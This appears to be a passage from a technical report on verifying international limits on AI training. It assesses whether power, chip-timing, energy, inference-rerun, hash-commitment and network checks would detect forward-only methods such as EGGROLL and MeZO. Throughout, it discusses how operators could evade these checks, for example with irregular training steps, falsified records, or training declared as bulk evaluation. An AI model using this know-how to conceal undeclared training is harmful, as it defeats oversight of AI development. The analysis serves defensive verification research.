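The rule might also detect MeZO, which sweeps through all the weights three times during its longer gaps between forward passes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, three sweeps take about 20 milliseconds on an H200 at full memory speed, just long enough for the rule. But the chip also generates random numbers during the sweeps, which could change the signal.

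EGGROLL is less likely to trigger the rule because its update may cause little or no dip in power unless the operator also uses Adam.

### The regular cycle

A verifier may not be able to attach a probe to every chip, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies detection with a single meter on the power supply of a whole facility. In a synchronous training run, all the chips compute together and then wait together for the all-reduce, usually about once a second, so the facility's power rises and falls with each step. In the paper's simulation, computation takes 55 to 80% of a step, and power typically drops by about 30% during the rest.

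Real runs don't keep perfect time, because one slow chip delays all the others. A detector that looks for a single fixed frequency can therefore miss them. Kimpson and colleagues follow the frequency as it changes:

1. They divide five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, they measure the strength of the frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. They find the sequence of frequencies, one per frame, that has the highest total strength after a penalty for each jump.

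A high score means the power has a persistent rhythm. The method detected at least 96% of simulated training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over at most half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm of training, and only making the training steps very irregular was effective. The strongest version of this method hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows. Over a whole day, the detector still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small training experiment, the method required 93% more compute to reach the same loss.

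All of these results come from simulated power readings. The model of training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real traces. A test on one chip wouldn't be enough to check the results, because a single chip has no all-reduce to wait for. On one A100, power varied by only about 0.4% over a training step.

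The generations of an evolution strategy also form a cycle. The detector searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but EGGROLL's generations took about 47 seconds in the Countdown run and about 10 seconds in an early version of its pretraining run, both on one GPU. With more chips, generations could be shorter and might fall within the detector's range. The verifier could also search for slower cycles by using longer frames.

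MeZO's steps can be short enough, but their rhythm may be faint. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the four sweeps in each step together take about 40 milliseconds on an H100 at full memory speed. That is 4% of a one-second step, while ordinary training in the simulation spends 20 to 45% of its time in the low-power phase. If random numbers were generated slowly, the low-power phases would be longer and easier to detect.

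Even a strong rhythm wouldn't show that a model was learning. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several other workloads with a regular cycle and classified them with three rules. All three labelled inference with regular bursts of requests as training in every trace. They warn that bulk evaluation of a model may produce a similar cycle. An evolution strategy also evaluates many copies of a model in regular rounds, so this detector might flag it. But the verifier couldn't tell from the rhythm whether the operator was training a model or testing one.

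They exclude training runs that don't proceed in synchronized steps. In an additional test, the three rules flagged between 47% and 100% of the traces from a simulated asynchronous run. The exclusion also matters for SOMA, the pretraining method whose experts train separately. If 256 experts had the same rhythm, their combined power swing would be 256 times that of one expert. With independent rhythms, the swings would partly cancel, and the total would typically be only about 16 times that of one expert, because 16 is the square root of 256.

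### Whether the chip is busy

On-chip counters are useful only if the operator can't falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari assume tamper-resistant hardware. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) consider the harder case where the verifier can trust neither the chip nor its host computer. The verifier sends puzzles, such as large matrix multiplications, to the chip and measures how long the answers take. The answers take longer if the chip is doing other work.

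In tests on two NVIDIA chips, the T4 and the H100, running a language model at the same time slowed the chips' answers to a verifier, and larger models generally slowed them more. Monfared and colleagues also filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data. The verifier asks at unpredictable times for a calculation that requires this data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer.

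Rahman and Tajdari describe this work as a way of detecting training, but the tests used only inference as the competing workload. The puzzles measure whether a chip is busy, and the memory test measures whether the reserved space is still free for the verifier's data. Monfared and colleagues did not calculate rates of false alarms or missed detections. Their methods don't depend on the backward pass, so they should respond to an evolution strategy much as they do to inference.

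The memory test could restrict ordinary training more than it restricts an evolution strategy. An 80 GB H100 has about 20 GB left after the verifier reserves 60 GB. According to the figures in *ESSAM*, that is just about enough to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an evolution strategy, while GRPO would need several more chips or a different way of saving memory.

### Which features would remain

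The table lists the main features and whether each is likely to appear in other kinds of training. The entries for EGGROLL, MeZO and local learning are predictions based on how the algorithms work.

| Feature | Cause in ordinary training | EGGROLL | MeZO | Local learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in memory use at the start | layer inputs, gradients and running averages | little, unless it uses Adam | little | yes, but possibly less |
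| Brief, deep dip in power | optimizer update | weak or absent, unless it uses Adam | likely | yes |
| Effects of heavy traffic between model copies | all-reduce of gradients | only if devices exchange weights or full updates | none, if devices exchange only slopes | yes |
| Power cycle of about a second | computation followed by a wait for the all-reduce | slower in published runs | possible, but perhaps faint | yes, if the devices are synchronized |
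| Delayed answers to puzzles | any heavy use of the chip | yes | yes | yes |

Existing detectors are most likely to work on local learning, which keeps most of these features. But its backward pass is shorter, so the phases take up different shares of each step, and a detector trained only on full backpropagation might be less accurate on it.

EGGROLL is probably the hardest of the three to detect, at least from power. Its remaining features are slow generations and repeated evaluation of the same model, and permitted work can have both. MeZO is in between, because its frequent weight changes could produce dips similar to those of an optimizer update.

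### Whether energy reveals training

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is a physical constraint on disguising training as inference. A backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them. They conclude that an operator can't make the two use equal amounts of energy without giving up the weight update.

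This conclusion doesn't hold for forward-only training. The threefold difference comes from the backward pass rather than the weight update. An evolution strategy skips the backward pass but still updates the weights, so its computation per token is close to that of inference.

Suppose a data center reports that its chips processed 1 trillion tokens in forward passes. If it had actually trained on 1 trillion tokens with backpropagation, it would have used about three times the expected energy, and an energy check could expose this. If it had instead trained without backpropagation, by running 1,000 perturbed copies of a model on the same 1 billion tokens, it would also have processed 1 trillion tokens but used close to the expected energy, so the check could miss it.

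Total energy does rise in pretraining, where forward-only methods have needed far more computation to learn the same amount. A verifier would notice this if the facility had too few customers to explain so much inference. In a facility that already runs a lot of inference, the verifier would need a reliable account of what the chips had produced. For post-training on reasoning tasks, the extra computation may be small or absent, so total energy would be much weaker evidence.

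Even for ordinary training, the argument works only if the verifier knows how many tokens the chips processed, because a power meter doesn't measure energy per token. The energy used in a 30-second window is the average power multiplied by 30 seconds, so a chip running at its power limit uses the same amount whatever it is computing. Rahman and Tajdari left absolute power levels out of the part of their classifier that separates training from inference so that it would work on different chips and models.

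In measurements from Microsoft's data centers, inference drew less power than training. This may be a poor guide to the power draw of forward-only training, because chat services spend much of their time generating one token at a time, which draws less power than processing a prompt. An evolution strategy that scores existing text runs only the higher-power kind of forward pass, the kind used to process prompts.

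Estimating the number of operations from energy is difficult too, because the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100, a factor of about 25. The number format alone accounted for a factor of 13.5, with 8-bit integers using the least energy and 32-bit floating-point numbers the most. The values of the numbers accounted for almost another factor of 2, because they affect how many transistors switch.

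From these measurements, they calculated how much undeclared computation a power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, the amount was 1.16 times what the chip could do in the same period at full speed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because undeclared work may use a faster format. This upper limit is cautious, and they don't claim an operator could reach it. The best schedule they constructed hid 0.41 times the chip's capacity. With much more information, including measurements from repeating the declared work, the upper limit falls to 0.059.

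The number format matters for EGGROLL, whose pretraining run used 8-bit integers. In one of Kimpson and colleagues' tests, each additional 8-bit operation took 0.53 picojoules and each additional 16-bit operation took 0.77. A verifier estimating operations from energy would therefore count only about 69% of the 8-bit operations if they assumed 16-bit arithmetic. Energy can still help check whether a facility's declared work is plausible, but it can't identify training by itself.

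### The experiment that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to record EGGROLL and MeZO running on real chips and run the existing detectors on the recordings. An experimenter could collect the nine counters and the current signal from an H200 at the same time, using several of the models that Gargiulo and Kulp already recorded. The runs should include both scoring existing text and generating answers, because these load the chip differently. Each recording should cover several generations of the evolution strategy, which could take five minutes or more instead of five seconds.

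The comparison workloads matter as much as the training runs. Bulk evaluation, document filtering and serving many customized versions of a model are all legitimate and may look similar to training. The closest comparison would be a program that perturbs and scores the same copies but never computes or applies an update. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a program that computes an update and then discards it can draw the same power as real training, so no detector that uses only power could separate the two.

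The experimenter would first test the detectors unchanged, with the false-alarm rate fixed in advance. Gargiulo and Kulp have released their recordings, and Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier, so other researchers could run this test without repeating all of the earlier work. The experimenter would then retrain the detectors on EGGROLL and MeZO recordings from some models and test them on recordings from other models. The experimenter should report results separately for windows with and without an update, since a detector may recognize only the update.

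Testing the facility-wide rhythm would require several servers and an external power meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure ordinary training on many GPUs, and the same equipment could also record training runs that use an evolution strategy or distributed MeZO.

If the unchanged detectors labelled the new runs as inference but the retrained ones labelled them as training, verifiers could solve much of the problem by adding examples of such runs to the detectors' training data. If the retrained detectors still confused them with runs of the program that never updates the model, better classifiers would probably not help much, and verifiers would need a different source of evidence.

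## Checks that do not depend on the training algorithm

An operator can declare what its chips computed, and a verifier can check whether the declaration is true and whether it explains all the chips' working time. The verifier then doesn't have to recognise training from its physical traces. An operator who secretly trained with an evolution strategy, which has no backward pass, would still have to submit false records or leave chip time unexplained. Researchers have built and tested some of these checks for inference, but most of the others are still designs.

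### Rerunning a sample of the work

For each request, the operator records the prompt, the answer, the model version and the seed of the random number generator. The verifier picks some records at random, runs the declared model on the same prompts and compares the results with the recorded answers.

Records from scoring perturbed copies of a model would fail this test. Each copy has parameters θ + σzᵢ instead of the declared θ, so it assigns slightly different probabilities to the next token. Evolution strategies need these differences, because the update has no direction if all the copies score the same. The operator could submit only records of genuine inference, but then the declaration would not account for the time spent on the copies.

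If a fraction p of the records is false, a verifier who checks k records at random finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 5% false records and 100 checks, that probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The total number of records hardly matters if it is much larger than k. The formula assumes that false records always fail the comparison, and that the operator can't change a record after learning which ones the verifier will check.

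In the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 7 hours, or 1% of a month. If each record covers the same amount of chip time, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of exposing the run. A compute penalty makes detection easier because the operator has to falsify more records.

Small post-training runs are much harder to find. Sarkar and colleagues tuned their 14-billion-parameter model in 384 GPU-hours, and this facility has 72 million GPU-hours a month. The verifier would need about 560,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding such a run. One H100 could do them in about 20 days if the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and each record has 6,000 tokens. False alarms are a larger problem. If one honest record in 10,000 failed the comparison, the verifier would have about 56 false alarms to investigate.

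### Numerical noise

Honest records can fail a check because chips round their results after each addition, so the total depends on the order in which they add the numbers. That order can change with the type of chip, the software or the number of requests the chip processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

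Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates this noise. Most inference software picks a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can reproduce the random numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how to check a whole answer in a single forward pass instead of generating it again. Karvonen and colleagues measure how far each recorded token's total falls below that of the token the verifier would have picked, and average this gap over many tokens.

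More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected a model whose weights the operator had rounded to four bits. It detected subtle changes less reliably. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, a small change in the sampling temperature was hard to tell from the differences between honest runs on A100 and H200 chips. The perturbations in an evolution strategy may also be subtle, and the experiments did not include them.

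The verifier can avoid most of the noise by recording more about each run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that inference on NVIDIA chips gives bit-for-bit identical results if five things stay the same: the chip model, the weights, the software, the way the chips share the model, and the batch size at each forward pass. The exceptions were some models with integer weights, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. In one test on a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. An exact comparison should reveal even a very small perturbation of the weights.

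The results also contain evidence about the batch size. An operator might add undeclared sequences to a batch of real requests, so that the chip did extra work while still answering customers. The extra sequences would often change the rounding in the customers' answers. However, some batch sizes give identical results, and in Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting the results for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software makes the results independent of batch size. Cankaya suggests that operators could be required to use software that keeps the dependence.

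### Declared training

A verifier can also rerun declared training from one saved version of the weights and check whether it produces the next saved version. MeZO should suit this well because the seeds and measured slopes are enough to reconstruct every update. Ordinary training is harder to reproduce exactly because some software for the backward pass adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

One proposed safeguard does depend on the algorithm. Baker and colleagues worry that an operator could submit code that copies finished weights out of the data instead of training a model. They suggest requiring the code to have the structure of gradient descent, with separate functions for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. An evolution strategy has no backward pass, so legitimate code for one would fail this requirement. The verifier would need a second template for evolution strategies,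 in which the update may depend only on the seeds and scores.

### Private data and secret weights

To rerun inference, the verifier needs customers' prompts and the model's weights, which the operator may refuse to hand over. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning it on a small "trusted cluster". The verifier provides and secures the chips, while the operator supervises their use and controls what information leaves the building. Ideally, the verifier learns only whether each record passed. They list building such clusters as an unsolved task.

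A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator prove that a result is correct without revealing the weights, but it is currently too slow. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one system needs 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the prompts adds only about 0.01% to the cost of inference. Storage also creates a privacy risk, which the operator could reduce by deleting records after a few days or keeping only a random sample chosen by the verifier. The rules could also exempt small customers, who would confirm their own use instead. But a customer might not notice if the operator answered with a somewhat smaller model, and the operator could use the saved chip time for undeclared work.

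### Parameter commitments

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. The operator can hash a model's weights and give the result to the verifier without revealing the weights. During ordinary inference, the hash should stay the same until the operator loads another model. Training changes the weights, so EGGROLL's Countdown run would have produced 618 new hashes in 8 hours.

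A hash from the operator proves only that the operator has a certain file, so the verifier also has to confirm that the chips used it. The verifier can rerun records with the committed weights or inspect the chip's memory, as in Shavit's scheme of stored snapshots. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor next to the AI chip that could save such snapshots and compare them with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

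The commitment has to cover everything that affects the forward pass. EGGROLL stores its perturbations as short lists, separate from the main weights, so a hash of the main weights alone would stay the same while a million different copies ran. Requiring a separate hash for each customized version would also help distinguish training from serving customers. Customers use the same customized versions repeatedly, but training with 30 copies per update over 200 updates would produce 6,000 versions, each used for only one round.

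Developers have already used a related method, called TOPLOC. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run on computers around the world. Each computer that generated answers also committed to the model's final internal results for every answer, and a trusted computer recalculated those results to confirm that the right weights had produced them. The paper says TOPLOC reliably detects altered models. Karvonen and colleagues disagree. They say its single threshold misses minor changes such as quantization. If they are right, TOPLOC could also miss the small perturbations of an evolution strategy.

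Commitments can also reduce the work of checking a long computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a framework for companies that fine-tune models for clients. The company hashes the data passing between blocks of layers, and the client later selects a block for a secure processor to recompute.

### Compute accounting

Even if every record is true, the operator may have left some work out. In compute accounting, the verifier compares the declared work with the time the chips were active. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the declared work explains this many chip-hours:

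declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose the declared inference accounts for 80% of a month's chip-hours at the facility with 100,000 accelerators. The other 20% is enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An operator using backpropagation could complete a training run 20 times as large as the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If training without backpropagation needs 30 times as much compute, the same chip time would give the equivalent of only 7 × 10²³ operations with backpropagation, which is below the limit.

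To rule out a run equivalent to 10²⁴ operations, the verifier could leave at most 1% of the month's capacity unexplained if the operator could use backpropagation, or 29% if the penalty were 30. Spreading the run over a year would reduce these limits to about 0.08% and 2.4%. The penalty therefore helps the verifier catch pretraining, but it helps little with post-training on reasoning tasks, where it may be close to 1 and a run may take only a few hundred chip-hours. Baker and colleagues designed their checks for work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

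Utilization is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from less than 1% to about 90%. An honest chat service might use only 10% of the peak, because it generates text one token at a time. If the verifier assumed 40%, the service's declared work would account for only a quarter of its chip-hours. If the verifier accepted 10% and the operator achieved 40%, three quarters of the chip time would be free for undeclared work.

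The verifier therefore needs details such as batch sizes and how the work divides between prompt processing and text generation. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilization from similar work and helping honest operators reach it. Estimating operations from energy use avoids assuming a utilization, but Kimpson and colleagues' results show how uncertain the conversion from energy to operations is.

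An operator could also exaggerate the declared work, for example by claiming to have run the same request several times. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting near-duplicate records. Such a limit could also help flag an evolution strategy, since its model copies often process the same text. However, it would also affect companies that legitimately sample many answers to one question.

### Network monitoring

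A busy chat service has to send its answers to customers. In Cankaya's paper, an average request has 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens. If all 100,000 accelerators served a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, they could process about 200 million tokens a second, of which 20 million would be answer tokens. Streaming one token to a customer adds about 200 bytes of formatting, so about 4 GB a second would leave the site. If the chips were this busy but the site sent out far less data, the operator would have to explain what the chips were doing.

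In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that would hash all traffic between a data center and the outside world. The operator would store the traffic, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. The verifier could later demand the data behind any hash, so the operator couldn't invent requests afterwards. The device would also rewrite packet headers and change packet timing to block hidden messages. They haven't built one, but they estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

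They point out that the device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data center, and wouldn't directly prevent the work itself. Limiting the volume of outgoing traffic is less effective against zeroth-order post-training than against ordinary training. A model's tuned weights take up gigabytes, but someone who already has the original weights may need only about 40 KB of MeZO's slopes to reconstruct them. The verifier therefore has to check the content of the traffic too. If the operator kept the new model on site and used it to answer customers, rerunning those answers with the declared weights would expose it.

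### How rules count operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings additional duties. To apply this threshold, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including any that contributed directly to parameter updates.

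The guidelines don't mention evolution strategies, but this definition would almost certainly include them, because the forward passes produce the scores that determine the update. The compute for copies that score badly should count too. In a similar case, the guidelines require a developer who generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10 to count the compute for all 100.

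Developers may leave out only those model evaluations that are purely diagnostic and don't improve the model. Scoring a perturbed copy can involve the same computation as evaluating a finished model, so whether the exclusion applies depends on how the developer uses the score. A verifier can't determine that from the forward pass alone.

Some of the counting formulas assume backpropagation:

- **Number of passes:** The guidelines multiply the number of forward passes by the operations in a "full pass", which includes a backward pass. For an evolution strategy, this gives about three times the true number.
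- **Parameters and tokens:** The formula 6PD multiplies 6 by the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D. In EGGROLL's largest pretraining run, 65,536 copies read each sequence. If D counted each sequence once, the result would be about 21,800 times too low.
- **Hardware use:** The number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and their average utilization give the total directly. This works for any training method.

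The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a developer using an evolution strategy would have to use the hardware formula or count the forward passes correctly. All operations count equally, so using 8-bit arithmetic does not lower the total. If forward-only training needs 30 times as many operations as backpropagation, a developer would reach 10²⁵ operations with a model that backpropagation could match with about 3 × 10²³. Forward-only training therefore reaches the threshold at a lower level of capability.

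The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. They also rely on the developer's own estimate, so they clarify what an operator must declare but don't reveal an undeclared run.

### Undeclared sites and permitted work

None of these technical checks covers a data center that the verifier doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret sites. They also warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, so the verifier may have to monitor fairly small sites. Methods that exchange only scores would make such joint runs easier.

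A different problem arises when an operator declares training as permitted work. For example, an operator running an evolution strategy could declare the perturbed copies of its model as a bulk evaluation of many model versions and supply a hash for each. The outputs would match the declared weights and the work would account for the chip time, even though the declared purpose was false.

The verifier would have to examine where each new version came from. A trusted cluster holding the declared versions and their scores could calculate the update an evolution strategy would make from them and compare the result with the next version. A close match would be strong evidence of training, but no source found so far describes such a test. Baker and colleagues propose a related rule requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference.

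Reinforcement learning is even closer to an evolution strategy, because it generates many answers to each question and is supposed to change the model's weights. If an agreement permits reinforcement learning up to some number of operations and counts evolution strategies the same way, the verifier can check the total number of operations without having to tell the two apart.

The checks require different kinds of access:

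| Check | State of development | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning inference | tested on NVIDIA chips | prompts, answers, weights, seeds and technical settings, inside a trusted cluster |
| Parameter commitments | a related method used in *INTELLECT-2*; memory snapshots are still a design | a hash of every version and a way to confirm which one ran |
| Compute accounting | design, with utilization still hard to estimate | number of active chips and records of all declared work |
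| Network monitoring | design | devices on every outside connection and access to stored traffic |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | established in other fields | private contact with employees |

The last of these also works for undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. It is unclear how well this would work if the operator told only a few loyal people the run's true purpose, and a small post-training run might need only a few people.
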